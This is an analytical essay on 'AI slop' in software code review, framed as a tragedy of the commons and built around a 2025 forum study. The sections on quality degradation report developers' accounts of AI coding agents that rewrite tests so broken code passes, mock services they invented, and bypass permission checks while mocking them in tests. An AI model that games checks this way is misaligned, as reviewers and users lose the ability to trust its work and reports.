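# AI slop in software development as a tragedy of the commons

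## What AI slop is and why code review is scarce

"AI slop" is low-quality output that people produce in bulk with generative AI. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, a study of how software developers talk about it, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analyzed 1,154 posts collected in September 2025 from Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They concluded that slop is a tragedy of the commons because each developer who generates work with AI saves time while burdening the people who have to check that work and the resources that all developers share.

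The conclusion depends on code review, a part of software work that outsiders seldom see. On most shared programs, someone else must read a programmer's change before it can be added.

### How a change gets into a program

Suppose a program crashes when a user leaves a date field empty, and a programmer wants to fix it. The program's files and their history are stored in a repository, often on a hosting platform such as GitHub. The programmer makes a separate copy to work in, edits a dozen lines, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge those edits into the project's main version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, other people discuss the request line by line, the author revises it, and somebody merges it once the reviewers approve and the automated checks pass. Reviewers work mainly from the "diff", a display of the lines the author added and removed.

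The automated checks come first and take little effort. The platform builds the program, runs the project's tests and scans the code for known kinds of security flaw. But tests catch only what somebody thought to test. They can show that an empty date no longer causes a crash, but a human reader has to judge whether the program should have accepted an empty date at all, or whether the fix belongs in a different file.

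In a company, code authors and reviewers are colleagues. Under Google's procedure, as the company described it before AI coding agents existed, the author sends a change to one or more reviewers, who comment on the diff. The author revises and replies, sometimes for several rounds over several days. Another engineer must agree that the code is correct and understandable. An owner of that part of the codebase must agree that the code belongs there, and will ask whether the team can maintain it. Someone certified in the programming language must agree that it follows accepted style. One person often does all of this, and an author who is also an owner may need only one colleague's approval. After approval, the author commits the change. Google's engineers came to value review more for keeping code understandable than for catching errors, because people read code far more often than they write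 it. They also spent a large part of their working time on review.

Google is stricter than most organizations. But organizations commonly require a minimum number of approvals and passing automated checks before anyone can merge, according to Microsoft's *Branch protections rules and review requirements*. GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests, and it does not count an approval from Copilot, its AI assistant, toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*.

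Open-source projects, which publish their source code for anyone to use and change, receive pull requests from strangers. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, small teams and companies tend to share one repository to which every member can write. Open-source projects more often let any outsider copy the repository (a "fork"), change the copy without asking permission, and propose the changes in a pull request. A maintainer runs the project and decides what goes into it. Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project* notes that in some projects only maintainers can add changes to the repository. Many projects have just one maintainer, according to *Maintainer*, a page from the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool.

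A project's sole maintainer may have to do by hand some of what a company automates. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* explains that the automated checks on an outsider's pull request may not start until a maintainer allows them. The maintainer then reads the diff, asks questions, merges or declines the change, and looks after the merged code in later years, when the contributor may have moved on. Many maintainers do all this unpaid. A company that runs short of reviewers can reassign staff or hire, but a volunteer project has to wait until somebody knows the code well enough to judge other people's changes and wants the job.

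*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026), a position paper that followed the forum study, calls this supply of time and expertise "reviewer capacity". It treats reviewer capacity as a finite resource that everyone who submits a change draws on. It cites Nadia Eghbal's 2020 book *Working in Public* for the point that maintainers were short of resources well before AI assistants became common.

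### The effort that used to limit submissions

The shortage was bearable because writing a change took effort too. To fix the empty-date crash, a contributor had to find the right file, understand the code around it, write the repair and test it. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, a post from February 2026, recalls that in the days of mailing lists, newcomers also had to subscribe, read along until they understood the project's customs, format the change correctly and explain why it mattered. This effort didn't guarantee good work, but it meant that most contributions came from people who had engaged with the project. RedMonk, a firm of industry analysts, argued that same month that maintainers had always expected some bad pull requests, but that submitting one used to take effort. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, has written that this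 natural filter was enough for his own projects for more than 20 years (quoted in a Plone forum post, *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs*).

The number of contributors a maintainer can keep up with depends on the ratio of writing time to review time. In a hypothetical project where a fix takes four hours to write and half an hour to review, one maintainer can keep pace with eight contributors. If writing time falls to five minutes and review still takes half an hour, one contributor can keep six maintainers busy.

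This filter was crude. It kept out capable people along with careless ones, and projects worked for years to make contributing easier, including by adopting the pull request and labeling easy tasks for beginners. It also let through many low-quality submissions. Mozilla and GNOME built formal systems for sorting incoming bug reports, most of which needed filtering before a maintainer could use them, and commercial scanning tools sent projects waves of automated reports long before generative AI. GitHub likewise treats low-quality contributions as an old problem. In its account, the change by February 2026 was that anyone could generate a pull request in seconds, while reviewing one took no less effort than before. GitHub sells an AI coding assistant, so it has little reason to exaggerate this change.

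Reviewers also lost a quick way to decide what deserved a close reading. Abigail Cabunoc Mayes, who works with open-source projects at GitHub, describes a maintainer who opens a polished pull request, notices that a few things seem off, and spends 45 minutes writing an encouraging reply with questions. The contributor then either doesn't respond or gives an answer that shows they can't explain the change. Her example is an illustration, not a measurement, but the reasoning is sound. Clean code and a quick response used to suggest that a contributor had spent time understanding the project, but people who haven't done so can now produce both with AI.

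The number of pull requests has grown a lot since the forum posts of 2025. Cabunoc Mayes cites GitHub's figure of nearly 45 million merged pull requests a month for that year. For the twelve months to September 30, 2026, the total was 1.3 billion, or about 108 million a month, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which reports on GitHub's annual review, *Octoverse* (2026). If GitHub counted the same way in both years, the monthly rate more than doubled. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step coding tasks with little supervision, wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. These figures measure activity, not quality, since an agent's draft may be excellent and the person who submitted it may have checked every line.

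Some evidence suggests that people have become the bottleneck in software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a May 2026 study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, estimates that successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits (saved changes) by a cumulative 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases (finished versions that users can install) by only 30%. The study attributes the difference to human bottlenecks between writing code and shipping it. Review is an obvious candidate, but these totals cannot separate it from other human work, such as deciding what to build.

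### What counts as slop

Baltes and colleagues take their definition of slop from outside software. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) covers culture at large, including office memos and surreal images on social media, and proposes three properties that most slop shares.

The first is superficial competence. The output shows skill that would require expertise without AI, but it lacks substance. A pull request might have tidy formatting, sensible names and a well-organized description, yet solve a problem that the project does not have. Asymmetric effort means that a short prompt has replaced nearly all the work the output would otherwise have required. RedMonk's typical offender pastes a bug report into ChatGPT and submits the result without checking that it works. Mass producibility means that the same person can repeat this across many projects.

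Kommers and colleagues measure the difference in effort between making something with AI and making it without. Baltes and colleagues focus on the gap between the effort of submitting a change and the effort of reviewing it. The commons argument needs this second gap, which does not follow from the first. A viewer can scroll past a low-effort image on social media in a second, but a project can spend half an hour on a low-effort pull request because it has to decide what to do with it.

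Kommers and colleagues offer the properties as a family resemblance, so they can't be used as a pass-or-fail test for a given pull request. They doubt that anyone will draw a sharp line around slop, and they even defend some of it because it meets demand too small or too specific to justify a human's labor. (A throwaway script that one person generates for private use would fit that defense, and no reviewer ever sees it.) Scholars were still arguing over the term in October 2026, when *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) reviewed the literature. It cited earlier work that found judgments of slop in text to be a matter of degree. Developers disagree as well. In the commons article, Baltes and colleagues count the padding in accurate but long-winded security reports as slop, while the lead developer of curl, who receives such reports, does not.

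Although its boundaries are vague, "slop" describes something that older terms miss. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood from an AI model, such as an instruction in a tutorial to use a component that does not exist. Slop can contain hallucinations, but it can also be accurate and still waste a reviewer's time, as when someone submits twelve correct paragraphs about a one-line fix. Spam serves a commercial or criminal purpose, such as advertising a gambling site in a comment under a bug report. Slop, however, often comes from people who mean well, such as a student who asks a chatbot to fix an open issue and submits the result, believing that it helps.

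AI slop is most similar to ordinary bad code, but it can be harder to detect. A beginner who copies the same twenty lines into four places may have spent an evening on it, and an experienced reader spots the problem at a glance. In one of the failures that developers described in the 2025 forum posts, an AI agent changed the tests so that broken code would pass. The automated checks then report success, and only a careful reader will find the fault.

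### Externalities and Hardin's pasture

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who caused it, such as factory smoke that dirties a neighbor's laundry. A contributor who tests a change thoroughly before submitting it creates this kind of benefit for everyone who uses the program. If the contributor skips the testing, a reviewer has to do it. The contributor doesn't pay for the reviewer's time, and so has no financial reason to consider it when deciding whether to submit.

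Bug bounties can make the problem worse. Many companies and some open-source projects run these programs, which pay outsiders for reporting genuine security flaws. Suppose a bounty is $500 and a report has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right. On average the report is worth $5 to the person who submits it, which is too little to justify an afternoon of work but enough to justify a minute with a chatbot. If each report takes two hours to check, the project spends 200 hours for every real flaw that such reports uncover. These numbers are made up, but maintainers know the pattern, and curl ended its bounty program in January 2026 because of it.

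Baltes and colleagues describe what happens when many people act on incentives like these as a tragedy of the commons, a term they take from an essay the ecologist Garrett Hardin published in *Science* in 1968. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all the herders in a district. Suppose there are ten herders, and one considers adding a cow that would earn its owner $100 and do $300 worth of damage to the grazing. The owner would collect the whole $100 but bear only a tenth of the damage, $30, and so gain $70, while the herders as a group would lose $200. Every herder has the same incentive, so they keep adding cattle until the pasture is ruined.

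The commons article compares contributors to herders, each additional pull request to another cow, and reviewers' time and expertise to the grass, though reviewers can refuse to review. Unlike the herders in Hardin's account, real herders often talk to one another about the pasture. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented many communities that preserved a shared resource by making and enforcing their own rules.

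## How the forum study was done and what it can show

The posts used to support the commons argument predate the coding agents of 2026. On September 26 and 27, 2025, Baltes, Cheong and Treude searched Hacker News and three subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) for the exact phrase "ai slop". They found 16 threads and dropped one because it described a successful use of AI. The corpus is the other 15 threads, which contain 1,154 posts.

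The corpus averages about 77 posts per thread, so nearly all of the posts are replies. A reply to a complaint about slop could be included without using the search term or agreeing with the complaint, so the posts are more varied than the term suggests.

The authors dropped a thread about AI working well. It would have told them little about how developers talk about slop, which was what they wanted to know, but removing it made the corpus more one-sided. They attribute the lack of favorable accounts to the search phrase, although the search had returned this one.

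### From posts to codes

In qualitative research, a code is a label that marks the theme of a passage. For example, a post about a review that took longer than making the change might receive the study's code "reviewer-burden".

The authors began with open coding, making up labels, or codes, as they read instead of taking them from a prepared list. They drew 40 codes from five of the threads. They then used axial coding, working out how the codes related and merging those that overlapped, which reduced the 40 to eight. Over ten revisions, the eight grew to 15.

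That number depends a good deal on judgment. Another team could have stopped at eight broad themes, or kept 25 narrow ones, and been just as faithful to the posts. The growth after the axial stage is mildly reassuring, though, because it suggests that the authors changed their scheme when posts didn't fit it, rather than forcing the remaining ten threads into categories drawn from the first five.

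The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to help refine the codebook (the list of codes and their definitions) and label the posts. Cheong, the second author, checked every label the AI had assigned and changed 234 of them. The researchers acknowledge that the AI could have introduced bias, and they offer this check of every label, rather than just a sample, as their safeguard.

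Having a person check the machine's labels is a good safeguard with some gaps. The person may accept a proposed label they would not have thought of themselves, and a wrong label is easier to notice than a missing one. When two people label the same posts separately, they can also report how often they agreed, which is not possible when someone only checks an existing set of labels. A machine can easily misread sarcasm, taking mock praise literally and recording a complaint as an endorsement. The authors gave 15.8% of the posts a code for sarcastic skepticism.

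For *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, one researcher coded 516 Reddit posts and comments by hand, and a second then checked the resulting themes for consistency and overlap. Plenty of qualitative work involves less checking.

The study sorts 14 of its codes into three clusters: Review Friction, Quality Degradation, and Forces and Consequences. The code for sarcasm is in none of them. The authors linked codes by hand when they considered them related, then ran the Louvain method, a standard technique for finding groups in a network, on those links. The clusters therefore reflect the authors' judgment about which codes are related, not a pattern discovered in the posts.

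The Louvain method looks for the grouping with the highest "modularity", which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if the links were placed at random and each code kept its number of links. For example, if six codes form two triangles joined by a single link, six of the seven links lie inside a triangle, a share of 0.86. Random placement would put half of the links there on average, so treating the triangles as two groups scores 0.36. Treating all six codes as one group scores zero, because every link falls inside the group even at random, so the method chooses two groups.

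The arithmetic is fine, but the clusters follow from the triangles the researchers chose to draw, so they summarize how the researchers think the themes connect. They would be evidence about the posts themselves if the researchers had linked codes that often appeared in the same posts.

### Searching for an insult

"AI slop" is an insult, and people who are happy with their AI tools have little reason to use it. The authors concede that their search favors people who already see the problem in these terms. It misses criticism that doesn't use the phrase and most neutral and favorable accounts.

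Keyword searches can miss most of the discussion of AI, even in communities devoted to it. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts written between November 2022 and June 2026, many of them from 21 communities that exist to attack, defend or debate AI. They first sampled posts from these communities by hand and found that a keyword search would have kept fewer than a third of them, so they collected every post instead. These are not programming forums, where a keyword search might keep a larger or smaller share.

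A search for "AI slop" can also turn up people who like it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* searched six subreddits, mostly about social media and AI blunders, for the same phrase and some spelling variants, covering January 2023 to October 7, 2025. Among the complaints were posts from people who found slop videos entertaining and from others who defended good AI content as something different from slop. The forum study's negative tone may therefore come partly from its subject, since a bad video can be funny but few people enjoy reviewing a bad pull request.

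*That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026) examines what happens when readers accuse a commenter of using AI, based on 25 million Hacker News and Reddit comments written between 2023 and 2026. The share of accusations that included a pejorative label rose more than tenfold on both sites, while older words for fakery, such as "shill", showed no such rise. "Slop" came to make up 94% of the pejoratives.

The researchers then compared human-written comments that readers had accused of being AI-written with similar comments that had not been accused. The stylistic features that distinguish AI prose from human prose did not predict which comments readers would accuse. The researchers concluded that the accusations did little to identify AI text and had become a form of gatekeeping over who sounded authentic.

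Those accusations concerned comments, and a programmer who reviews a pull request has more evidence, since the contributor may have said that an agent wrote the change or may be unable to explain it. The finding is still a reason for caution, because it comes from the same two sites that the forum study used. When a poster calls a colleague's work "AI slop", it shows that the poster was annoyed, but we need other evidence to conclude that AI produced the work or that the work was bad.

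### How much weight the posts can bear

The most common code, "structural-drivers", covers the incentives that reward slop. The authors applied it to 256 posts, or about 22% of the corpus. They applied the two rarest codes, for the loss of skills and the loss of trust between collaborators, to 29 posts each. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that developers worry nine times as much about incentives as about losing their skills.

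The authors set out to capture the range of developers' views, and they warn that the frequencies do not generalize to developers as a whole. One reason is that people in a thread respond to its opening message and to one another. A single angry post about bug bounties can draw fifty replies on the same subject and sharply raise the count for incentives.

When a sample comes in clumps like this, statisticians divide the number of posts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of posts in each clump and *ρ* measures how alike posts in the same clump are, with 0 meaning no more alike than any other posts. If *ρ* is 0.1, a modest value chosen for illustration, and each thread has 77 posts, the 1,154 posts carry about as much information as 134 independent ones. No such formula corrects for the choice of search term, and estimating how many developers hold a view requires surveys.

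Some of the posts quoted come from open source, but many others come from company teams. Unpaid maintainers who receive pull requests from strangers are the natural example of a commons. Company teams are quite different. One poster described executives who pasted AI output into technical discussions as the answer to every problem, and another described a team of six reviewers who faced 30 pull requests a day. An employer that loses money on review can quickly change its own policy, while a volunteer maintainer has no such authority over strangers.

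The quotations are also unevenly spread across threads. Four of those on corporate pressure and the loss of craft come from a single Reddit thread.

The authors' best argument for their method is that people wrote the posts for their own reasons, without being asked. In an interview or survey, people may misremember events or give the answer they think will make a good impression. The authors say unprompted posts avoid this, but they acknowledge that they know little about the posters and could not ask them follow-up questions. The corpus also lacks any comments that their writers deleted before the search.

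This defense is more convincing about memory than about the wish to make a good impression. Forum posters also have an audience, which can vote their posts up or down, and a good joke at AI's expense will probably do well in a thread about slop. The gatekeeping that *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* describes is an unprompted social performance of this sort.

Most of these weaknesses matter little for the study's purpose. One detailed, truthful account is enough to show that a problem can occur, such as an agent inventing an external service and then building a fake version of it to test against. The 15 threads contain many such accounts, and researchers can then measure how common each problem is. The authors recommend surveys, interviews and studies that follow projects over time, as well as searches not limited to the phrase "AI slop".

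The age of the posts is a harder limitation to overcome. The authors accept that findings about AI tools can go out of date within months. They suggest that particular failures may disappear while the "structural dynamics" (the incentives to produce more than others can check) persist. This prediction is plausible, but posts from 2025 cannot confirm it.

Suppose a newer model makes half as many mistakes, so that a reviewer needs only 15 minutes for a pull request that used to take 30. The reviewer's workload halves if the number of pull requests stays the same, but grows by half if the number triples. Whether workloads have grown or shrunk since September 2025 depends on the number and quality of pull requests, and on how closely reviewers still feel they have to read them.

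### Who called it a tragedy of the commons

The forum study first appeared in March 2026 on arXiv, a server for research papers, and later in *IEEE Software*, a magazine for practitioners, under a revised title. The basic figures did not change in the revision. Press coverage from April already gives the same 1,154 posts, 15 codes and three clusters.

The Decoder's report *Study maps developer frustration over "AI slop"* warns that the search term skewed the corpus heavily toward critics, and that the study does not represent the opinion of developers in general. Yet it says the study's central finding is that "the critical developers describe AI slop as a tragedy of the commons".

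The description of AI slop as a tragedy of the commons is the authors' own. None of their 15 codes refers to a commons. The idea appears in the discussion section, where they interpret their results and cite Hardin's essay. They attribute overuse of the commons to three mechanisms: metrics that are easy to game, corporate demands for speed, and developers' loss of control over how they work.

The posters the study quotes on these subjects drew other comparisons. One accused contributors of stealing maintainers' time. Another likened AI to offshoring, which makes the nominal task cheaper and the supervision more expensive. Neither is a tragedy of the commons. Hardin's herders ruin a pasture that they themselves depend on, rather than taking what belongs to someone else, as a thief does.

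The Decoder's mistake is understandable, because the study's abstract reads "Our findings frame AI slop as a tragedy of the commons", which sounds as though the framing came out of the data. The authors have published the corpus with all its labels, so anyone can search it for posters who used the phrase. Even if a few posters did, the framing would not be a finding, because the authors did not code the idea as a theme in the posts.

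This is legitimate, since interpreting what people say is part of a qualitative researcher's job, but it affects how much evidence there is for the theory. In the commons article, posted in April 2026 and revised in June, Baltes and colleagues make the claim in their own voice ("we argue"). They say AI slop depletes reviewer capacity, the integrity of codebases, public knowledge, trust between collaborators, and the supply of future talent. They draw on the forum study as companion evidence.

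The posts are fair evidence that some developers felt these burdens in 2025, but much weaker evidence that the burdens arise in the way Hardin described. To establish that, one would have to show that the people who submit slop share a resource with the people who review it, that each submission leaves less of the resource for everyone else, and that the submitters gain by continuing anyway.

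## What developers said in the 1,154 posts

In the posts collected in September 2025, developers wrote more often about why people produce slop than about the work of reviewing it. Baltes and colleagues coded 978 of the 1,154 posts. Many posts touched on several themes, so they applied codes 1,603 times, or about 1.6 per coded post. The most common codes were the incentives behind slop (256 posts), the limitations of AI tools (227), ways to counter slop (226), and sarcasm (155). The least common were the loss of skills and the loss of trust between collaborators, with 29 posts each.

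The code closest to the commons argument, "reviewer-burden", is not among the four most common. It appears in somewhere between 29 and 155 posts. Nine codes fall in that range, and they average 76 posts each. Baltes and colleagues call the imbalance between generating code and reviewing it "a dominant theme", which is hard to reconcile with "reviewer-burden" covering at most 16% of the coded posts.

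The low rank partly reflects how finely the researchers divided the subject. Spotting AI-written code, losing trust and proposing countermeasures are separate categories, even though someone who wants to cap the size of pull requests has presumably found large ones tiring to review. Still, posters who complained about slop said at least as much about who was to blame and what was wrong with the tools.

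In an earlier version of the study, Baltes and colleagues also reported which codes often appeared in the same posts. Complaints about employers imposing AI often appeared with complaints about incentives, and statements about responsibility often appeared with proposed countermeasures. The codes in each pair belong to the same cluster, so their co-occurrence in posts gives some support to the Louvain method's grouping. Sarcasm appeared most often with the codes for incentives and the limitations of AI.

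### Review friction

The six reviewers on the team that faced 30 pull requests a day had to review five each. If each pull request took half an hour to read, a reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day reading, not counting time for questions or revised versions. If the team required two approvals for every change, that would double to five hours.

Other posters were bothered more by the state of the changes they received than by the number. One described being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". A reviewer is normally the second person to read a change, after its author. When an author submits an agent's output unread, the reviewer has to do the author's checking too. Another poster complained that colleagues were making reviewers do their job for them, because the reviewer worked out what was wrong with the AI's code and in effect wrote its next prompt. A third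 said that development now took less time but review took more, and saw no overall benefit.

Reviewers tried to identify AI-written changes by looking for emojis in code comments, comments that narrate the program step by step, wordiness, and characters that people seldom type. One wrote that "if the comment has an emoji it's a guarantee". Another claimed to need only five minutes with a pull request of one or two thousand lines to tell that AI had written nearly all of it. Posters rarely learn whether such guesses are right, and an author can easily delete an emoji. Even reviewers who guess correctly still have to judge the code itself, because AI-written code may work perfectly well.

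Unresolved suspicion damages trust. One poster described a comment that "smells like AI but I just can't prove it". Another had read an agent's pull request and wrote, "I don't know how you could trust any of it". Both posts have the same code, but the first poster doubted a person's honesty, while the second doubted a tool's reliability. A programmer can distrust a tool and still work happily with a colleague who uses it, if the colleague checks the output. The commons argument is about trust between people, so some of the 29 posts under this code may be weaker evidence for it than the label suggests.

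Many posters agreed that developers should answer for the code they produce with AI. One wrote, "It's not AI's code, it's my code". At least one employer had made this a formal policy. Developers there always owned their pull requests, could never shift responsibility to AI, and could expect the quality of their pull requests to count in their yearly performance reviews.

The countermeasures that posters proposed or already used were mostly ordinary good practice applied more strictly. One group of reviewers refused any pull request of 500 lines or more. Others made authors review their own changes before requesting a colleague's review, or asked them to walk a reviewer through the code and explain their choices. All of these measures make the author do more work. Another suggestion was a second review by an outside team, which might catch more mistakes but takes more reviewer time, which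 was already scarce.

### Quality degradation

The code for AI limitations covers failures that posters blamed on the tool rather than on its user. In several of their examples, the AI had removed the warning sign of a problem without fixing the problem.

Posters complained that AI tools used "setTimeout", a JavaScript function that delays an action for a fixed time, instead of properly fixing timing bugs. For example, a web page may crash because it tries to display a customer's name before the name has arrived from the server. A proper repair makes the page wait until the name arrives. With a half-second delay, the page works on the developer's fast connection but still crashes for a customer on a slow one. Posters also described AI tools that dealt with type errors by switching off the check. Some programming languages check in advance that each value is of the expected kind, such as a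 number. Labeling a value "any" turns off that check, but the program may still receive a word where it needs a number. In other cases, posters said, the AI deleted faulty code instead of fixing it.

Posters said agents could compound their own errors. They described "death loops", in which an agent confidently tried one wrong fix after another, and agents that rewrote tests so that broken code would pass.

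One poster's agent had "hallucinated external services, then mocked out the hallucinated external services". A mock is a stand-in for an outside service. For example, a shop's programmers don't want to charge a real credit card every time they run their tests, so they write a small fake of the payment company's system that returns the same responses. This is normal and useful as long as the fake resembles the real system. In the poster's case, the program called a service that didn't exist and the mock returned a response, so everything appeared to work. Tests that used the mock couldn't expose the mistake, because the agent had made up both the service and its responses. A reviewer had to know, or look up, that no such service existed.

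One poster explained these failures by saying that almost all code ever written is "mediocre (or worse)" and that models have learned to reproduce it without understanding. If most human code is mediocre, then mediocre AI code is no worse than what reviewers were already reading, and the complaint is about its volume.

Posters described what these failures do to a codebase. One wrote that working fast with AI also means accumulating technical debt faster. Technical debt is the future work that a shortcut creates, such as an afternoon spent finding out why a page waits half a second.

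Some shortcuts are dangerous immediately. In many web applications, every request passes through middleware, which can check whether the user is allowed to see the requested data. One poster described a pull request in which the AI had made the middleware stop early, so that it skipped most of that check. A change like that could let one customer read another's invoices. The tests still passed because the AI had also mocked much of the permission system in them.

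Developers can only post about flaws that someone has found, so the 1,154 posts may understate the damage. But flaws caught in review are kept out of the software, so posts about them are better evidence of reviewers' work than of decaying software.

Posters also worried about the material that programmers learn from. One had begun to find documentation and tutorials that left out essential steps, were wrong, or relied on a component that didn't exist. But another poster in the same thread pointed to another cause. Since 2022, technology companies had laid off many of their developer relations staff, who kept documentation up to date and made sure that the sample code ran. Documentation would have suffered from those layoffs even without AI, and it's impossible to tell from the posts how much each contributed to the decline.

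Another code covers people who don't understand what they submit. One reviewer asked the people who submitted a pull request whether they knew what their code did. They didn't, and the reviewer's team did not approve it. In a more extreme case, a designer used AI to build a complete application with React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. The result was such a mess that the company hired a freelancer, who removed more than 90 of its roughly 100 files. The people who wanted the application also paid for the repair, so this was waste but not an externality.

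The last code in this cluster is skill atrophy, the fear that developers who rely on AI will lose their abilities or never acquire them. One poster accused colleagues of letting AI do their job while they "slowly let their brains rot away". A Hacker News commenter described the problem as a Catch-22. Using AI well takes an experienced engineer, but engineers gain experience by doing the work without AI, so it is unclear where the next experienced engineers will come from.

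### Forces and consequences

Many of the incentives that posters blamed reward quantity. GitHub profiles show a graph of daily activity, which employers sometimes look at. Bug bounties pay for reports, and search engines can reward websites for publishing a lot of text. None of these incentives accounts for the time other people spend checking the work. The authors see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, which they phrase as "what gets measured gets gamed".

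Other incentives were less tangible. One poster noted that vendors sell AI as a way to develop software faster than competitors, and thought this gave developers an extra, half-conscious reason to rush work into production to achieve the promised speed. On this account, a team that has bought a tool to save time will feel some pressure to show that the tool saves time, even if nobody sets a bad target.

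The "mandated adoption" code covers AI that developers had no real choice about using. One poster's company had pushed its teams to adopt Cursor, an AI code editor, and the poster's description of the result gave the study its title. The code also covers the executives who answered every technical problem with pasted AI output. Developers have to reply politely to a boss, though they can close a stranger's bad pull request without explanation.

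In posts coded as craft erosion, developers mourned work they had enjoyed. One asked what was gained by saving an hour or two of pleasant coding only to spend the same time on unpleasant cleanup. Another, who reviewed code, said a colleague's badly written program might still contain "pieces of brilliance" that showed how deeply its author understood the problem, but found nothing of the kind in AI slop. A third, nearly 40, wrote: "I used to love technology. Now I'm coming to loathe it". Economists would count the loss of this enjoyment as real, though it is hard to price. It also affects whether people will keep reviewing for free, since enjoyment is much of what volunteers get from the work.

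The remaining topical code, workforce disruption, covers jobs and hiring. One poster had encountered "Fake LinkedIn profiles, fake GitHub, fake resumes. In a few cases even fake people". Another had hidden details on their LinkedIn page after somebody copied them into fake profiles. Recruiters are in much the same position as code reviewers, although these fakes are fraud and a student who submits a chatbot's fix may mean well. A convincing application now takes little effort to produce but as much effort as before to check, and honest applicants face more suspicion as a result.

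Developers were sarcastic about all of this. One poster, in mock sympathy, told someone they would never know the joy of spending their scarce free time on bug reports that the authors hadn't bothered to write. Another called outsourced AI slop "the final boss", after the hardest opponent in a video game. Baltes and colleagues suggest that developers were using humor to cope, though some may have been trying to entertain other readers.

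### From incentives to missing reviewers

In the commons article, Baltes and colleagues connect these themes as causes and effects. Incentives reward volume, so people submit AI output without checking it properly. Reviewers have to check it instead, and bad code enters programs when they can't keep up. Trust declines, volunteers resign, and too few newcomers learn enough to replace them. Posters reported some of these steps from experience and predicted others.

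The evidence that incentives lead to unchecked output is strongest for companies. The poster whose employer promoted Cursor saw both the promotion and the slop that followed. In open source, posters mostly had to guess at strangers' motives. One predicted that AI tools would "just be weaponised by people trying to boost their profile".

Nine months after the study's search, a maintainer described contributions that fit this forecast. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) reports that over the previous year outsiders had become far more likely to send a pull request than an issue, which describes a problem without proposing a change. Security reports had also multiplied, and often came with an AI-generated fix. Neil suspects that much of this comes from people trying to improve their profiles. They can ask Claude to list interesting projects, find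 problems in them and submit fixes, without using the projects or caring about them. Recruiters who screen candidates by their GitHub activity see only a frequent contributor.

Neil saw the change in contributions first-hand but is guessing at the motive, and attributes the guess to "the cynical part of me". One contributor had made almost no contributions anywhere on GitHub from late 2018 until a couple of weeks earlier. Somebody building a profile for a job search would leave a record like that, but so would a lapsed programmer who had found that AI made it possible to help out again. The two might send identical pull requests, and the maintainer would spend the same time on both.

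Posters gave much better evidence for the next step, that unchecked output makes more work for reviewers. They counted the pull requests, read the code nobody else had read, and put questions to authors who couldn't answer them. They could be wrong about whether AI wrote a particular change, but probably not about the time they spent reviewing it. The commons argument depends most on this step, and the evidence for it comes from experience, though fewer posts mention it than mention incentives.

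There is less evidence that overworked reviewers then let bad code through. Posters saw firsthand that AI tools produced the setTimeout delays and disabled checks. It is less clear how much of this code reached users, since in several of the most vivid stories somebody stopped it or cleaned it up. Some posters were openly making predictions, including one who thought that using AI at scale was "likely to lead to severe degradation of software quality across the board".

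A few posters said they had lost trust because of their own experience. If this distrust spread, it would add to the workload, because reviewers would have to read every line of routine changes that they could skim if they trusted the colleague who wrote them. Slop would then slow down the review of good work too. The posts make this plausible, but 29 posts are too few to show that it was happening widely.

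The final step, a shortage of experienced reviewers, was almost entirely a prediction. The developer who had come to loathe technology reported being tired of "the AI slop treadmill" but did not report quitting. The Catch-22 concerns engineers who have not yet been trained. A poster can see that a junior colleague writes weak code, but it would take an experiment to find out what that colleague would have learned without AI.

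Baltes and colleagues add their own prediction that programmers could learn from tutorials that AI has filled with errors and then pass the errors on. They present this as a human version of model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when developers train AI models on the output of earlier models. Programmers have some protection because they can run a tutorial's example and see that it fails, which a model in training usually can't do.

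So the posters had experienced the middle of the process, but they were mostly inferring how it began and predicting how it would end. Hardin's argument depends on the end, since a tragedy of the commons requires the resource to run down. A team that struggles to review 30 pull requests a day has a serious problem, but it may still have all six of its reviewers next year.

### Posters who saw it differently

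Some developers in the corpus liked AI. The one who expected software quality to fall "across the board" began by saying "I'm actually pro-AI and I use AI assistants for coding". The poster thought AI was useful when used carefully but worried about how companies would deploy it. Someone can gain from a practice and still expect its general adoption to do harm. Of all the posters quoted, this one comes closest to a herder in Hardin's essay who can see that the pasture is being overgrazed.

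Another poster looked forward to the mess, predicting "a huge demand for people who can clean up" and that the work would be done "for a good price". This gives a reason to doubt the forecast that experienced developers will disappear. If companies pay well for repairs to AI-written programs, programmers have a reason to keep their skills sharp, as this poster intended to, and students have a reason to learn them. The designer's application shows that at least one such job already existed in 2025. But this remedy depends on somebody being willing to pay, and an open-source project with no budget has to hope that someone volunteers.

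The principle "It's not AI's code, it's my code" more directly challenges the idea that slop must end in tragedy. An author who accepts it reads and tests the AI's output before anyone else sees it, so the reviewer is again the second reader. The employer that counted pull requests toward performance reviews also gave authors a selfish reason to care about quality. Economists call this internalizing an externality, because the person who causes the harm now bears some of it. It works when a manager can identify who wrote what and can withhold a raise. A maintainer dealing with strangers has to rely on their conscience and reputation, and a contributor with no reputation in the project has little to lose.

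The Decoder described an objection that the search phrase had largely kept out of the corpus. Its proponents argue that as AI improves, it will matter less whether code looks good to a human and more whether it works and AI agents can maintain it. An OpenAI employee predicted that people would soon stop reviewing AI-generated code by hand. The employee expected some system failures that would be unusually hard to debug, but thought they would get resolved. If that is right, reviewer capacity is a resource that software development will soon no longer need.

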